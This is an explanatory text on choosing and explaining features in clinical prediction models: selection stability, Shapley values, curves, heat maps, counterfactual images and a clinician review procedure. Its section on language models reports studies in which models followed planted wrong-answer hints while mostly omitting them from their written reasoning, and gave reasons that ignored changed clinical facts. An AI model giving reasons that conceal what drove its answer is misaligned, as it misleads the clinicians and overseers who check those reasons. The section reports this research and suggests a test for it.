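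Urea and creatinine are waste products that the kidneys clear from the blood. Both rise when the kidneys fail, so a model can often use either one. But urea also rises when a patient is dehydrated or bleeding into the gut. Creatinine depends on muscle mass, so it can look normal in a frail patient with failing kidneys.

If the two scaled results were identical in every patient, and the best model gave them a combined weight of 0.6, it could put all 0.6 on urea, all of it on creatinine, or 0.3 on each. The predictions and the lasso penalty, 0.6λ, would be the same in each case, so the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. Real results differ slightly, so data from a few unusual patients can determine which test the lasso keeps.

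The elastic net reduces this problem by adding some of the ridge penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights. The squares add up to 0.36 if one feature takes all the weight but only 0.18 if the two share it equally, so sharing gives a smaller penalty. Breheny shows in *High dimensional data analysis* that the elastic net always gives such a pair equal weights, while equal weights are only one of the lasso's possible solutions. A plain filter would keep both tests, and Boruta is designed to do so, but recursive elimination could discard either with hardly any loss of accuracy.

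A clinician who sees urea on the list may suspect that the model detects dehydration and ask whether patients had received fluids before the blood test. If the list has creatinine instead, the clinician may think of chronic kidney disease and worry about elderly patients with little muscle. The panel could approve one model and object to the other even if both gave nearly everyone the same score. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (Salih, 2024) describes a similar problem with glucose and insulin, which tend to rise together in people without diabetes but can mean different things to a doctor. Salih recommends choosing between such features on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

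The lasso can also leave out most of the relevant features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, simulated data with 100 features, 50 of them relevant and strongly correlated with one another. When they tuned the lasso for the best fit, it missed 38 of the 50 relevant features and included 12 irrelevant ones. When they also tuned it for stability, it included no irrelevant features but still missed 39 relevant ones. A panel should not conclude that a feature is unimportant because the lasso left it out.

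### Repeating the selection

Developers can check how much a list of selected features depends on the particular patients by repeating the selection on resampled data. In the usual method, the bootstrap, they draw patients at random from the original group, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and roughly a third don't appear at all. The developers run the whole selection on hundreds of these samples and record which features are picked each time. Stability selection, a related technique, uses random halves of the data and a range of values for λ, and keeps the features that are picked often enough.

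*A nomogram for predicting the risk of persistent coronary artery aneurysms*, a 2026 study of children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels, ran the lasso on 1,000 resamples. The lasso selected the size of the widened coronary artery every time, age under 12 months in 97.9% of runs and delayed treatment in 83.0%. It selected fibrinogen, a clotting protein, in 79.7% and creatinine in 53.4%. A cut-off of 80% would narrowly exclude fibrinogen, although chance alone could shift its rate by three percentage points either way over 1,000 runs. Cut-offs are also a matter of convention. The chest radiography study used 80%, and others use 60% or 70%.

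A low selection frequency can mean that a feature is weak or that a similar feature is often selected instead. Three blood tests that often rise together in liver disease, GGT, AST and ALT, were selected in 56.3%, 54.9% and 53.1% of the Kawasaki runs. Those figures alone cannot show whether each test was a marginal choice or whether nearly every run included at least one of them. *Predicting Step 2 CK Performance Using Automated Feature Selection and Nested Cross-Validation*, a study of medical students' exam results, repeatedly picked the best four predictors of a later exam score. Marks in surgery appeared in only 37.56% of resamples, which the paper attributes to their correlation of 0.68 with marks in medicine. Marks in the gastrointestinal unit appeared in only 6.98%, but they stayed in the final model because they fitted the full dataset well. The final list of four predictors does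 not show how rarely they were selected.

Accuracy does not reveal this kind of instability. Okyere and Nyanney (2026), in *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, used 30 measurements of cell nuclei to distinguish malignant from benign breast lumps. The lasso, the elastic net and ridge regression each misclassified one of the 115 test cases. But over 1,000 resamples, only nine features appeared in more than 70% of the lasso models, compared with 22 for the elastic net. The largest radius, perimeter and area measure nearly the same thing, and all three passed the 70% threshold with the elastic net, but only the radius did with the lasso. Ridge regression kept all 30 features, so its selection was perfectly stable but did not shorten the panel's list.

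Feature selection is much less stable in small samples. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a model built from 49 patients with acromegaly, a hormone disorder, that uses three image features to predict whether a drug will work. When the selection was repeated on 1,000 resamples of the data, it picked these features only 50.5%, 27.0% and 15.5% of the time, respectively. For six of the 49 patients, most of the resampled models also gave the opposite prediction to the published model. A panel that approved those three features would have learned little about what predicts the drug's effect.

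### Scoring the agreement between lists

Selection frequencies describe single features. To measure the stability of a whole list, researchers compare lists from different runs in pairs. They can use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose an algorithm chooses three of six features, A to F, and picks {A, B, C} in one run and {A, B, D} in another. The lists share two of the four features that appear in either, so the index is 0.5.

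That sounds better than it is, because two lists of three drawn blindly from six features would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.37. Kuncheva's index corrects for chance. In the form given in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014), it is

(r × d − k²) / (k × (d − k))

where d is the number of candidate features, k the length of each list and r the number of features they share. Here it comes to (2 × 6 − 9) / (3 × 3) = 0.33. Blind choice would give an average overlap of 1.5 features and perfect agreement would give three, so an overlap of two is a third of the way from luck to perfection. If there had been 600 candidates instead of six, the same lists would score 0.66, because chance would hardly ever produce such an overlap. The Jaccard index would still be 0.5.

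When there are more than two runs, researchers average the index over all pairs of runs. Nogueira and colleagues generalise Kuncheva's index to lists of different lengths and show that the generalised index equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between doctors. They use kappa's scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. This scale does not apply to the Jaccard index.

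Suppose C is urea and D is creatinine. The score of 0.33 makes the selection look less stable than it is, because both runs chose A, B and a kidney test. Hamer and Dupont, in *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, describe an algorithm that always picks one feature from each of two closely correlated pairs, but not always the same one. With many candidates, the usual index is about a third, although every list carries essentially the same information. An index by Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, accounts for the correlations and gives them a perfect score of 1. Hamer and Dupont show that this index can fail when the number of correlated features varies between lists, and propose an alternative that also considers how much each feature contributes to the model.

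Both numbers are useful to a panel. If the ordinary index is low and the adjusted one is high, the algorithm has found a consistent signal, but its choice of features is partly arbitrary. If both are low, the panel should probably not review the list yet.

Developers can often make feature selection more stable with little loss of accuracy. In a simulation by Nogueira and colleagues, an elastic net tuned only for the best fit had a stability of 0.34. A heavier penalty raised this to 0.98, and the error rate stayed at 14%. Real data may not allow such a large gain without more errors, but developers can only find out by measuring stability.

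### Choosing diagnosis codes for opioid use disorder

*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) compared five ways of selecting features on the records of 11.8 million US patients who had received an opioid prescription. About 1.2% had a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. Each method ranked 1,908 categories of diagnosis code from the year before the prescription. The team then trained the same kind of neural network from scratch on the top 50 to 500 categories, with 12 runs for each list.

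Recurrence enrichment, a filter, favours codes that appear at more visits among patients with the disorder than among those without it. Gradient sensitivity measures how strongly each code would influence an untrained model. The third method trains boosted decision trees and ranks codes by their Shapley values, and the fourth is the elastic net. For the fifth, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge each code from its description and the number of patients with and without the disorder who had it. The team then had the model shortlist 100 codes, told it to put clinical judgement ahead of frequency, and gave it no individual records.

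The team reported the area under the precision-recall curve as well as the AUC. This area is the share of flagged patients who have the disorder, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and it is more informative than the AUC when an outcome is rare.

| Selection method | AUC, 500 codes | Precision-recall area, 500 codes | Jaccard index between resamples, 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.291 | 0.983 |
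| Boosted trees with Shapley values | 0.901 | 0.266 | 0.765 |
| Elastic net | 0.886 | 0.216 | 0.689 |
| Recurrence enrichment | 0.846 | 0.191 | 0.950 |
| Language model | 0.844 | 0.191 | not reported |
| All 1,908 codes | 0.911 | 0.458 | no selection |

Ding and colleagues conclude that about 300 codes may be enough, because further gains were small. The AUC supports this conclusion, but the area under the precision-recall curve does not, since it was 0.247 for the best list of 300 and 0.458 for the full set. That is a large loss, though it may be worth accepting if a short list lets clinicians check the model.

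The elastic net's index of 0.689 means that two resamples typically shared about 82 of their 100 codes, even with millions of patients. Gradient sensitivity was almost perfectly stable, but its formula adds the contributions from patients with and without the disorder instead of subtracting one from the other. A code can therefore rank highly just because it is common in both groups, and how common a code is hardly changes between resamples. The resulting lists still predicted best, but their stability is not evidence that the codes are linked to opioid use disorder.

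The lists also depended on the method. Any two of gradient sensitivity, boosted trees and recurrence enrichment shared 38 to 60 of their top 100 codes, far fewer than the same method's lists shared across resamples. Only 23 codes appeared on at least four of the five lists. Resampling with a single algorithm cannot reveal this dependence, so developers should also try a second method.

The language model's list differed most from the others, sharing at most about 27 of its 100 codes with any of them. Ding and colleagues suggest using such a model to propose candidates or adjust a ranking, not to make the selection alone. The comparison may slightly disadvantage the language model, because they instructed it to exclude codes for the consequences or treatment of the disorder and describe no such exclusion for the other methods. Some of the other methods' better performance could therefore come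 from leakage. The paper also does not explain how a shortlist of 100 became lists of 300 and 500.

Resampling patients would be a weak test of a selector that is given only descriptions and totals. Developers would learn more by checking whether the list changes when they reword the prompt or reorder the codes. A language model's choices may also look convincing to a panel because both rely on a code's medical meaning, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that the code predicts anything.

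### What the panel should receive

The panel needs more than the names of the chosen features. It should see how often the selection picked each one, and which correlated features the algorithm left out. The entries for an invented sepsis model might look like this:

| Chosen feature | Chosen in resamples | Correlated features left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 99% | None |
| Creatinine | 47% | Urea (chosen in 52%; one or the other in 99%) |
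| Platelet count | 51% | None |

Creatinine and platelet count are selected about equally often but need different responses. The model almost always includes a kidney test, so the panel can decide whether urea or creatinine makes more sense for the hospital's patients. Platelet count has no obvious substitute, and whether it is selected depends on the sample, so the panel may ask the developers to leave it out or collect more data. In either case, the developers can retrain the model and report how much the change reduces accuracy.

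The 99% for lactate shows only that the pattern is consistent in these patients. All the resamples come from the same records, so a scanner trace or a late billing code could also reach 99%. The panel still has to ask why the feature predicts the outcome, and to answer that, the panel also needs to see how the model uses the feature.

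## Showing clinicians how a model uses each feature

A panel that approves "temperature" as a feature of a sepsis model still doesn't know how the model uses it. The model may raise the risk for both fever and unusually low temperature, as a doctor would. Or it may have learned only that risk rises with temperature, in which case it gives a cold patient with sepsis a low risk score. The feature list is the same in both cases, so reviewers need to see how the prediction changes with temperature.

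### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model depends on a feature across all patients. Developers shuffle the feature's values among the test patients and record how much worse the predictions become. If shuffling lactate lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.81, the importance of lactate is 0.05. Boruta also shuffles feature values during selection, but developers calculate permutation importance on the finished model, without retraining it.

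The resulting bar chart quickly shows when a model depends heavily on something it should not use, such as a late billing code. As Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, it does not show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk, or at what level the risk changes. Asthma could have ranked high on such a chart for the pneumonia network without anyone seeing that it lowered the predicted risk.

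Correlated features can also look less important than they are. If a model uses both urea and creatinine, shuffling either one barely reduces its performance because the other still provides most of the same information. Both bars are therefore short, and a reviewer may conclude that the model hardly uses kidney function. Developers can avoid this by shuffling the two together.

### Shapley values

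A doctor treating a patient wants to know how each feature affected that patient's score, rather than its average effect over thousands of patients. Shapley values give each feature a share of the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a fair way for players to divide what they had won together. SHAP is the usual software for applying it to models.

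The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where p is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have this patient's values and the others vary as they do among other patients. The second bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

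Suppose a model uses only lactate and age, and the average risk is 10%. Mrs. Berg's predicted risk is 20% with only her lactate filled in, 16% with only her age, and 32% with both.

| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 20 − 10 = 10 | 32 − 20 = 12 |
| Age, then lactate | 32 − 16 = 16 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 13 | 9 |

Lactate gets 13 points and age 9, which add up to the 22 points between the average patient and Mrs. Berg.

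On its own, a high lactate would add 10 points, and old age would add 6. The other 6 of the 22 points are added only when a patient has both, and the formula splits them equally between the two features. A reviewer who sees 13 and 9 cannot tell that a high lactate raises the model's prediction more in an old patient than in a young one.

A model with 66 features has about 70 billion billion sets of features to average over. An exact shortcut exists for decision trees, but for many other models the software uses only a sample of the sets. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that rerunning such a sampling method gives different numbers even when the patient's data haven't changed. Developers should run it several times before anyone interprets a small difference.

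Developers can show a panel a plot of many patients' Shapley values, with one dot per patient and a colour for whether the feature's value was high or low. The plot shows the direction of a feature's effect and how much it varies between patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a small but medically important group can go unnoticed among the other dots.

### Why a Shapley value describes the model and not the disease

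The 13 points are lactate's contribution to the model's estimate of Mrs. Berg's risk. A drug that lowered her lactate would not necessarily cut her risk by 13 points, since lactate is mostly a sign of poor circulation. A Shapley value can also correctly describe how a dangerous model works. For example, asthma would have a negative Shapley value in a model that has learned the asthma pattern.

Shapley values also depend on which patients are used to calculate the average. If the hospital compared Mrs. Berg with intensive care patients, whose average predicted risk might be 30%, her values would add up to only 2 percentage points instead of 22, although her score would still be 32%. A chart of Shapley values should therefore state which patients the average comes from.

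The software also needs values for the features that are not yet filled in. It can take them from any patient, which may combine Mrs. Berg's lactate with the blood pressure of a healthy 20-year-old. Or it can take them from patients whose lactate is similar to hers. This avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

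### Curves that show direction and thresholds

A curve is the natural way to show the temperature problem. To draw a partial dependence curve, developers set every patient's temperature to 35 °C, average the model's predictions, and repeat this at 36 °C, 37 °C and so on. Padmanabhan and colleagues used this method on a random forest that predicted heart disease. One of its features was how far a segment of the ECG drops during exercise. Predicted risk rose slowly up to a drop of 2 mm, then steeply, and levelled off at about 70% beyond 3 mm. A cardiologist can agree or disagree with the details of this curve, which is impossible with a bar chart.

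A partial dependence curve is an average over patients, so it can hide those for whom the model's prediction moves in the opposite direction. When Padmanabhan and colleagues drew a separate line for each patient, some lines for the same ECG feature rose steadily while others were U-shaped. When features are closely correlated, changing one and leaving the rest fixed also produces combinations of values that no real patient could have.

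In a generalized additive model, the curves are the model itself. It has the form

log(risk / (1 − risk)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data for one feature. To calculate a patient's risk, a reader looks up the patient's value on each graph, adds the results to the constant β₀, and converts the total to a probability. Suppose everything except lactate gives a risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the lactate curve stands at 0.7 for this patient. Adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a risk of about 18%.

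The readable pneumonia model was of this type. Such graphs still need careful reading. When two features are correlated, the model can split their effect between them, so each curve looks flatter than doctors expect. At extreme values, where there are few patients, a curve may rise or fall by chance, so developers should print the number of patients under each part of it. The simple form also leaves out the combined effects of features, such as old age with high lactate. Developers can add some of these as extra terms and display them as coloured grids.

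### When two explanations disagree

LIME is the main alternative to Shapley values for explaining a prediction about a single patient. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then uses the formula's coefficients to explain how each feature affected the prediction.

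Padmanabhan and colleagues applied Shapley values and LIME to the same heart patient and the same random forest. In the Shapley chart, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk most, by 15 percentage points. In the LIME chart, it lowered the risk by only 2 points, and the main reason for the low predicted risk was the absence of chest pain during exercise (13 points). Both methods showed the slope of the ECG segment raising the risk. But a doctor who saw only the Shapley chart would have come away with a different main reason from one who saw only the LIME chart.

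In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often explanations disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. The team turned these criteria into measures of agreement, so that two lists of five top features with three in common have a feature agreement of 0.6. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlations in this comparison were below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0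 when the orders are unrelated. The team also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of their answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

When the two methods rank features differently, often neither is wrong, because they measure different things. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes a diabetes model with 12 features in which high blood pressure ranked first by Shapley value and last by permutation importance. According to the paper, the model also had entries for hypertension and high cholesterol, which could stand in for blood pressure once its values were shuffled. The same problem arises with urea and creatinine. The paper's wider evidence is weak, since none of the correlations between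 the methods was statistically significant and the abstract and introduction give different figures, but the mechanism is well understood.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME also varies from model to model. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, a study of eye-movement signals, reports rank correlations between the two of 0.83 for a random forest but only 0.24 for a single decision tree, the simplest model tested. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, the top three features under both methods were the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age.

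Padmanabhan and colleagues reasonably say that agreement between methods increases confidence in a feature. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) adds that agreement cannot prove that either method is faithful to the model, and that two methods may agree and still be wrong if they test the model on patients who could not exist. The better check is to change the disputed feature in the patient's record, within realistic limits, and run the model again.

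### Heat maps on X-rays

An X-ray has no named features to rank, so developers usually show a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the prediction. By its last layers, a neural network has reduced the image to a coarse grid, and Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on that grid. One of the networks tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) had a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with 1,024 numbers in each. Grad-CAM weights each number by how much it raises the score for a finding, adds up the weighted numbers in each square and keeps the positive totals. The software then stretches the 100 squares over the X-ray and smooths them, which makes the heat map look more precise than it is.

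A reviewer can use the heat map to judge whether the model drew on a plausible part of the image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heat-map methods with outlines of ten kinds of finding drawn by two radiologists. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images, and all seven methods located the findings less well than this group did. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but for seven of the ten findings its brightest point fell inside the outline significantly less often than the radiologists' points. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the model or the map causes such misses.

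The gap remains with more recent models. Using images from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues found that the brightest point was in the right place for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with a newer type, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

A map may match the radiologist's marking only because the finding's position is predictable. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) replaced the area each map highlighted with a box of the same size elsewhere, for example at the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box scored 100% on a loose measure of overlap, because the heart is always in about the same place. Qiu also built a new kind of map that overlapped better with radiologists' boxes than Grad-CAM did. But when Qiu covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the classifier, the new map was the least accurate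 of the three tested. Developers who choose the map that radiologists like best may therefore choose one that describes the model less accurately.

Heat maps that miss the disease can be the most useful ones. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heat maps and found 54.3% acceptable, while 26.7% missed the disease entirely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware. The model may have relied on the leads, as other models have relied on chest drains, and reviewers would need to know that. But the heat-map method may have highlighted the leads only because they are bright, in which case the model needs no repair. Developers can find out by covering the leads and running the model again.

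An odd-looking map does not reliably show that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this at the hospital where they had trained their models and at hospitals in California and Hanoi, where between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest rather than elsewhere in the picture. For one network, this measure separated true findings from false ones with an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 in California and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better at all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. The measure is crude, since a map counts as good if it lies anywhere on the chest. But they argue convincingly that a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as sensible as that of a true finding.

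### Changing the image until the answer changes

Heat maps show which part of an image affected a classifier's answer, but not which features of that part mattered. This limitation matters most for skin lesions, where colour, texture and pattern all occupy the same spot. A counterfactual image is a real picture that software has altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. Experts compare the versions and describe what changed.

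DeGrave, Cai and colleagues give the most thorough example, an audit of five skin-cancer classifiers, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the classifiers were publicly available smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the team built the fifth to resemble the winner of a public competition. In the audit, the classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it.

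For each classifier, the team trained one image generator for ordinary photographs and another for magnified images taken with a dermatoscope. Each generator learned to make two realistic versions of a picture that stayed close to the original, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also change things that had no effect on the classifier. If hair disappeared as a side effect, for example, a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used it. The team therefore altered the training so that the generator changed an attribute only when doing so changed the score.

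The team then removed pairs with visible flaws and pairs whose scores had not changed as intended. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs, thousands of images in all, in random order and without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference the dermatologists found for every classifier, and it nearly always pushed the score towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to a blue-white veil, a recognised sign of melanoma. But the scores also depended on the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. For the competition-style classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in one direction in 42% of pairs of magnified images. In ordinary photographs,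 darker surrounding skin pushed all the classifiers towards melanoma. This effect was most frequent in the competition-style classifier, which had been trained only on light skin.

A generated image might mislead the experts, so the team checked one finding directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 magnified images by a simple calculation and ran the classifiers again. One classifier scored pinker images as more benign and one of the apps scored them as more malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. A change of lamp or camera setting could therefore change a patient's result. The team could not check most of the other attributes this way, because no reliable method exists for adding, say, an irregular pigment pattern without changing anything else.

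The audit also cannot separate skin tone from lighting, since darker skin and dimmer lighting both make the background darker. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed and had words for, and how often they noted an attribute does not measure how strongly it affects the score. The app that agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant was not the most accurate classifier, so a panel should not take agreement with experts as a sign of accuracy.

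The display shows that a classifier uses an attribute but not how it came to use it. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, who co-wrote the audit, suggests that a training set may have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. Someone would have to look at the training images to confirm this. In the audit's magnified images, hair mostly pushed the score the other way, towards benign.

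Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a similar method at Google, in which a multidisciplinary panel reviews the generated images. Such images are now of high quality. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish altered retinal scans from real ones. Realism makes the images easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses every difference between an altered image and the original.

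### Finding features inside a network

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining what a network computes between its input and output. The unnamed numbers in the hip-fracture network are hard to interpret partly because each one is usually part of many patterns, so the same value may reflect a fracture in one image and a metal implant in another.

Developers train a second, smaller network to convert those numbers into a much longer list, perhaps 20,000 entries, and then rebuild the numbers from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers. It also penalises using many entries at once, often with the same kind of penalty that the lasso places on its weights. As a result, nearly all the entries are zero for any one image, and each entry tends to stand for one recurring pattern. A radiologist looks at the images in which entry 4,117 is highest, sees that they all contain a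 chest drain, and names the entry "chest drain".

The panel then has something like a list of features for an image model. But people name the entries by guessing from example images, and an entry may respond to something else those images share. The autoencoder never rebuilds the network's numbers perfectly, so the list omits some of what the network uses, and retraining the autoencoder can divide the patterns differently. The network may also detect what an entry describes without using it for its prediction. To test this, developers set the entry to zero, rebuild the numbers and see whether the score changes.

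### Written reasons from language models

A large language model that reads a patient's notes has no list of features for a panel to review. It can write out its reasons before or with its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is easier to read than any chart, and a doctor can check every medical statement in it. But the statements may all be true and still have had little influence on the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) observes that a checklist verifies what a model has stated, not why it stated it, so testing the reasons requires changing something and observing the result.

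*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions with such changes. The clearest result came from adding a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models followed it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The researchers had added the hint themselves, so they knew that the written reasons usually left out what had changed the answer.

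In another test, they blanked out the passage that the model had quoted in one step of its reasoning, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They took this as likely evidence that many of the steps did not really cause the answer. This evidence is weaker than the hint result, because exam questions often contain more clues than are needed to answer them. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and a doctor might well name the rare syndrome with one of these clues missing. Putting the correct option in the same position in all the example questions, another suspected influence, also made hardly any difference.

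Afolabi and colleagues also summarise two studies from 2025. Ji and colleagues built a benchmark of medical questions with seven types of hint, and found no model that was highly accurate, resistant to misleading hints and open about them. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers", and every model's accuracy dropped substantially. This suggests the models had partly been recognising familiar answers, whatever reasons they gave.

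Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in the questions, for example from "acute" to "chronic" mountain sickness. One model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the written reasons nor the answer. The rate varied from 26% to 96%, and most of the 11 were small models that anyone can download. Keeping the same answer was usually not a mistake, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed, but the written reasons should have reflected the new fact.

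A model can answer correctly without relying on the reasons it gives. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that the reasons models gave for correct clinical answers often had less influence on the answer than the reasons they gave for wrong ones. This may be because a model can answer an easy question without working through it. The evidence above comes mainly from exam-style questions, and newer versions have replaced the three commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, so the exact rates may not apply to a hospital's current system. The hospital can run the same kind of test on its own notes. If a language model recommends antibiotics for Mrs. Berg and cites her lactate, staff can change the lactate to a normal value in a copy of her notes and see whether the recommendation or the reasons change.

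### Choosing a display

Developers should choose the display according to what the reviewer has to decide, and pair it with a check on the model itself.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Display | Check to run with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most overall? | Permutation importance | Shuffle correlated features together |
| Does risk rise and fall at sensible values? | Curves of a generalized additive model, or partial dependence curves for a black box | Show the number of patients at each value; for partial dependence, add lines for single patients |
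| Why did this patient get this score? | Shapley values | State who the average patient is; change the top feature and run the model again |
| Where in the image is the evidence? | Heat map | Cover the highlighted area and run the model again |
| What visible property changes the answer? | Counterfactual images | Make the same change directly where possible, as with colour |
| Which patterns does the network detect? | Sparse autoencoder | Set the entry to zero and see whether the score changes |
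| Did a fact in the notes affect a language model's answer? | Answers with and without that fact | Repeat the test, because answers can vary between runs |

For a model built on named measurements, a panel should probably start with the curves. Clinicians know which way risk should move with temperature or lactate and roughly where it should turn, but few have an opinion on whether lactate should get 13 points or 10. Shapley values are more useful for cases the curves cannot explain, such as a patient with normal results and a high score.

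## Putting the features to a panel of clinicians

Clinicians can find a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it, so a panel that only discusses a list of features will probably approve most of them. The members need a procedure that specifies what they look for, what they see first and how they settle disagreements.

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), at the University Hospital Münster in Germany, describe such a review in unusual detail in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They built a generalized additive model to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Three people then spent four hours reviewing the model's 85 graphs, 80 for single features and five for pairs of features, and removed 18 of them.

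### Who sits on the panel and what they receive

The three members of the Münster panel were a senior physician in the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer. A panel needs both kinds of medical knowledge, because a doctor who treats these patients knows whether a low blood count should raise the risk, and someone who works with the records knows how each value got into them. Five of the 18 graphs showed results of a clotting test. The team realised from the number of patients at each value that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting since 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied.

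The developer has to be there to explain the graphs, but also has an interest in the model passing. A larger panel can let the developer answer questions without voting. For a sepsis model like Mrs. Berg's, the panel should also include a nurse, because nurses record many of the values and know why someone took an extra measurement.

The panel should agree on what counts as a fault before it sees any features. Hegselmann and colleagues in Münster chose four faults: a graph might reproduce unfair differences in care, reflect a quirk of data collection, contradict medical knowledge or be impossible to interpret. They found at least one fault in 33 of the 85 graphs but kept 15 of those, because they removed a graph only if the fault was clear and affected many patients. They call this rule vague and expect that reviewers would often disagree about what to remove.

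In *Trust at every step*, Antweiler and Fuchs (2025) suggest a way to make such rules more exact. Clinicians and data scientists first write down a claim about the model, then the requirement it must meet, and later the evidence that the model meets it. For example, they might claim that the model works equally well for different groups of patients, and require its accuracy to vary by less than 5% between them. A sepsis panel could claim that no feature depends on treatment for sepsis, and require every value to have a timestamp earlier than the first antibiotic order.

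For each feature, the panel needs an exact definition, the unit, the period it covers, who or what records it and how often it is missing. A name such as "carbon dioxide" is not enough if the model uses the spread of a patient's carbon dioxide readings over the last day. The Münster team could not work out what that feature's graph meant for patients, and it marked 17 graphs in all as impossible to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians choose interpretable features before the model is trained.

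### Five questions

The review form can be short:

1. Will staff know this value at the moment of prediction?
2. Could it record a clinician's suspicion, or a treatment that has already begun?
3. Does the predicted risk move in a plausible direction as the value changes?
4. Would the value mean the same in another hospital?
5. What is missing from the list?

Some of this overlaps with PROBAST+AI, a checklist for judging studies of prediction models. As *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients* summarises it, the features should be clearly defined, measured consistently, available when the prediction is needed, and assessed without inappropriate knowledge of the outcome.

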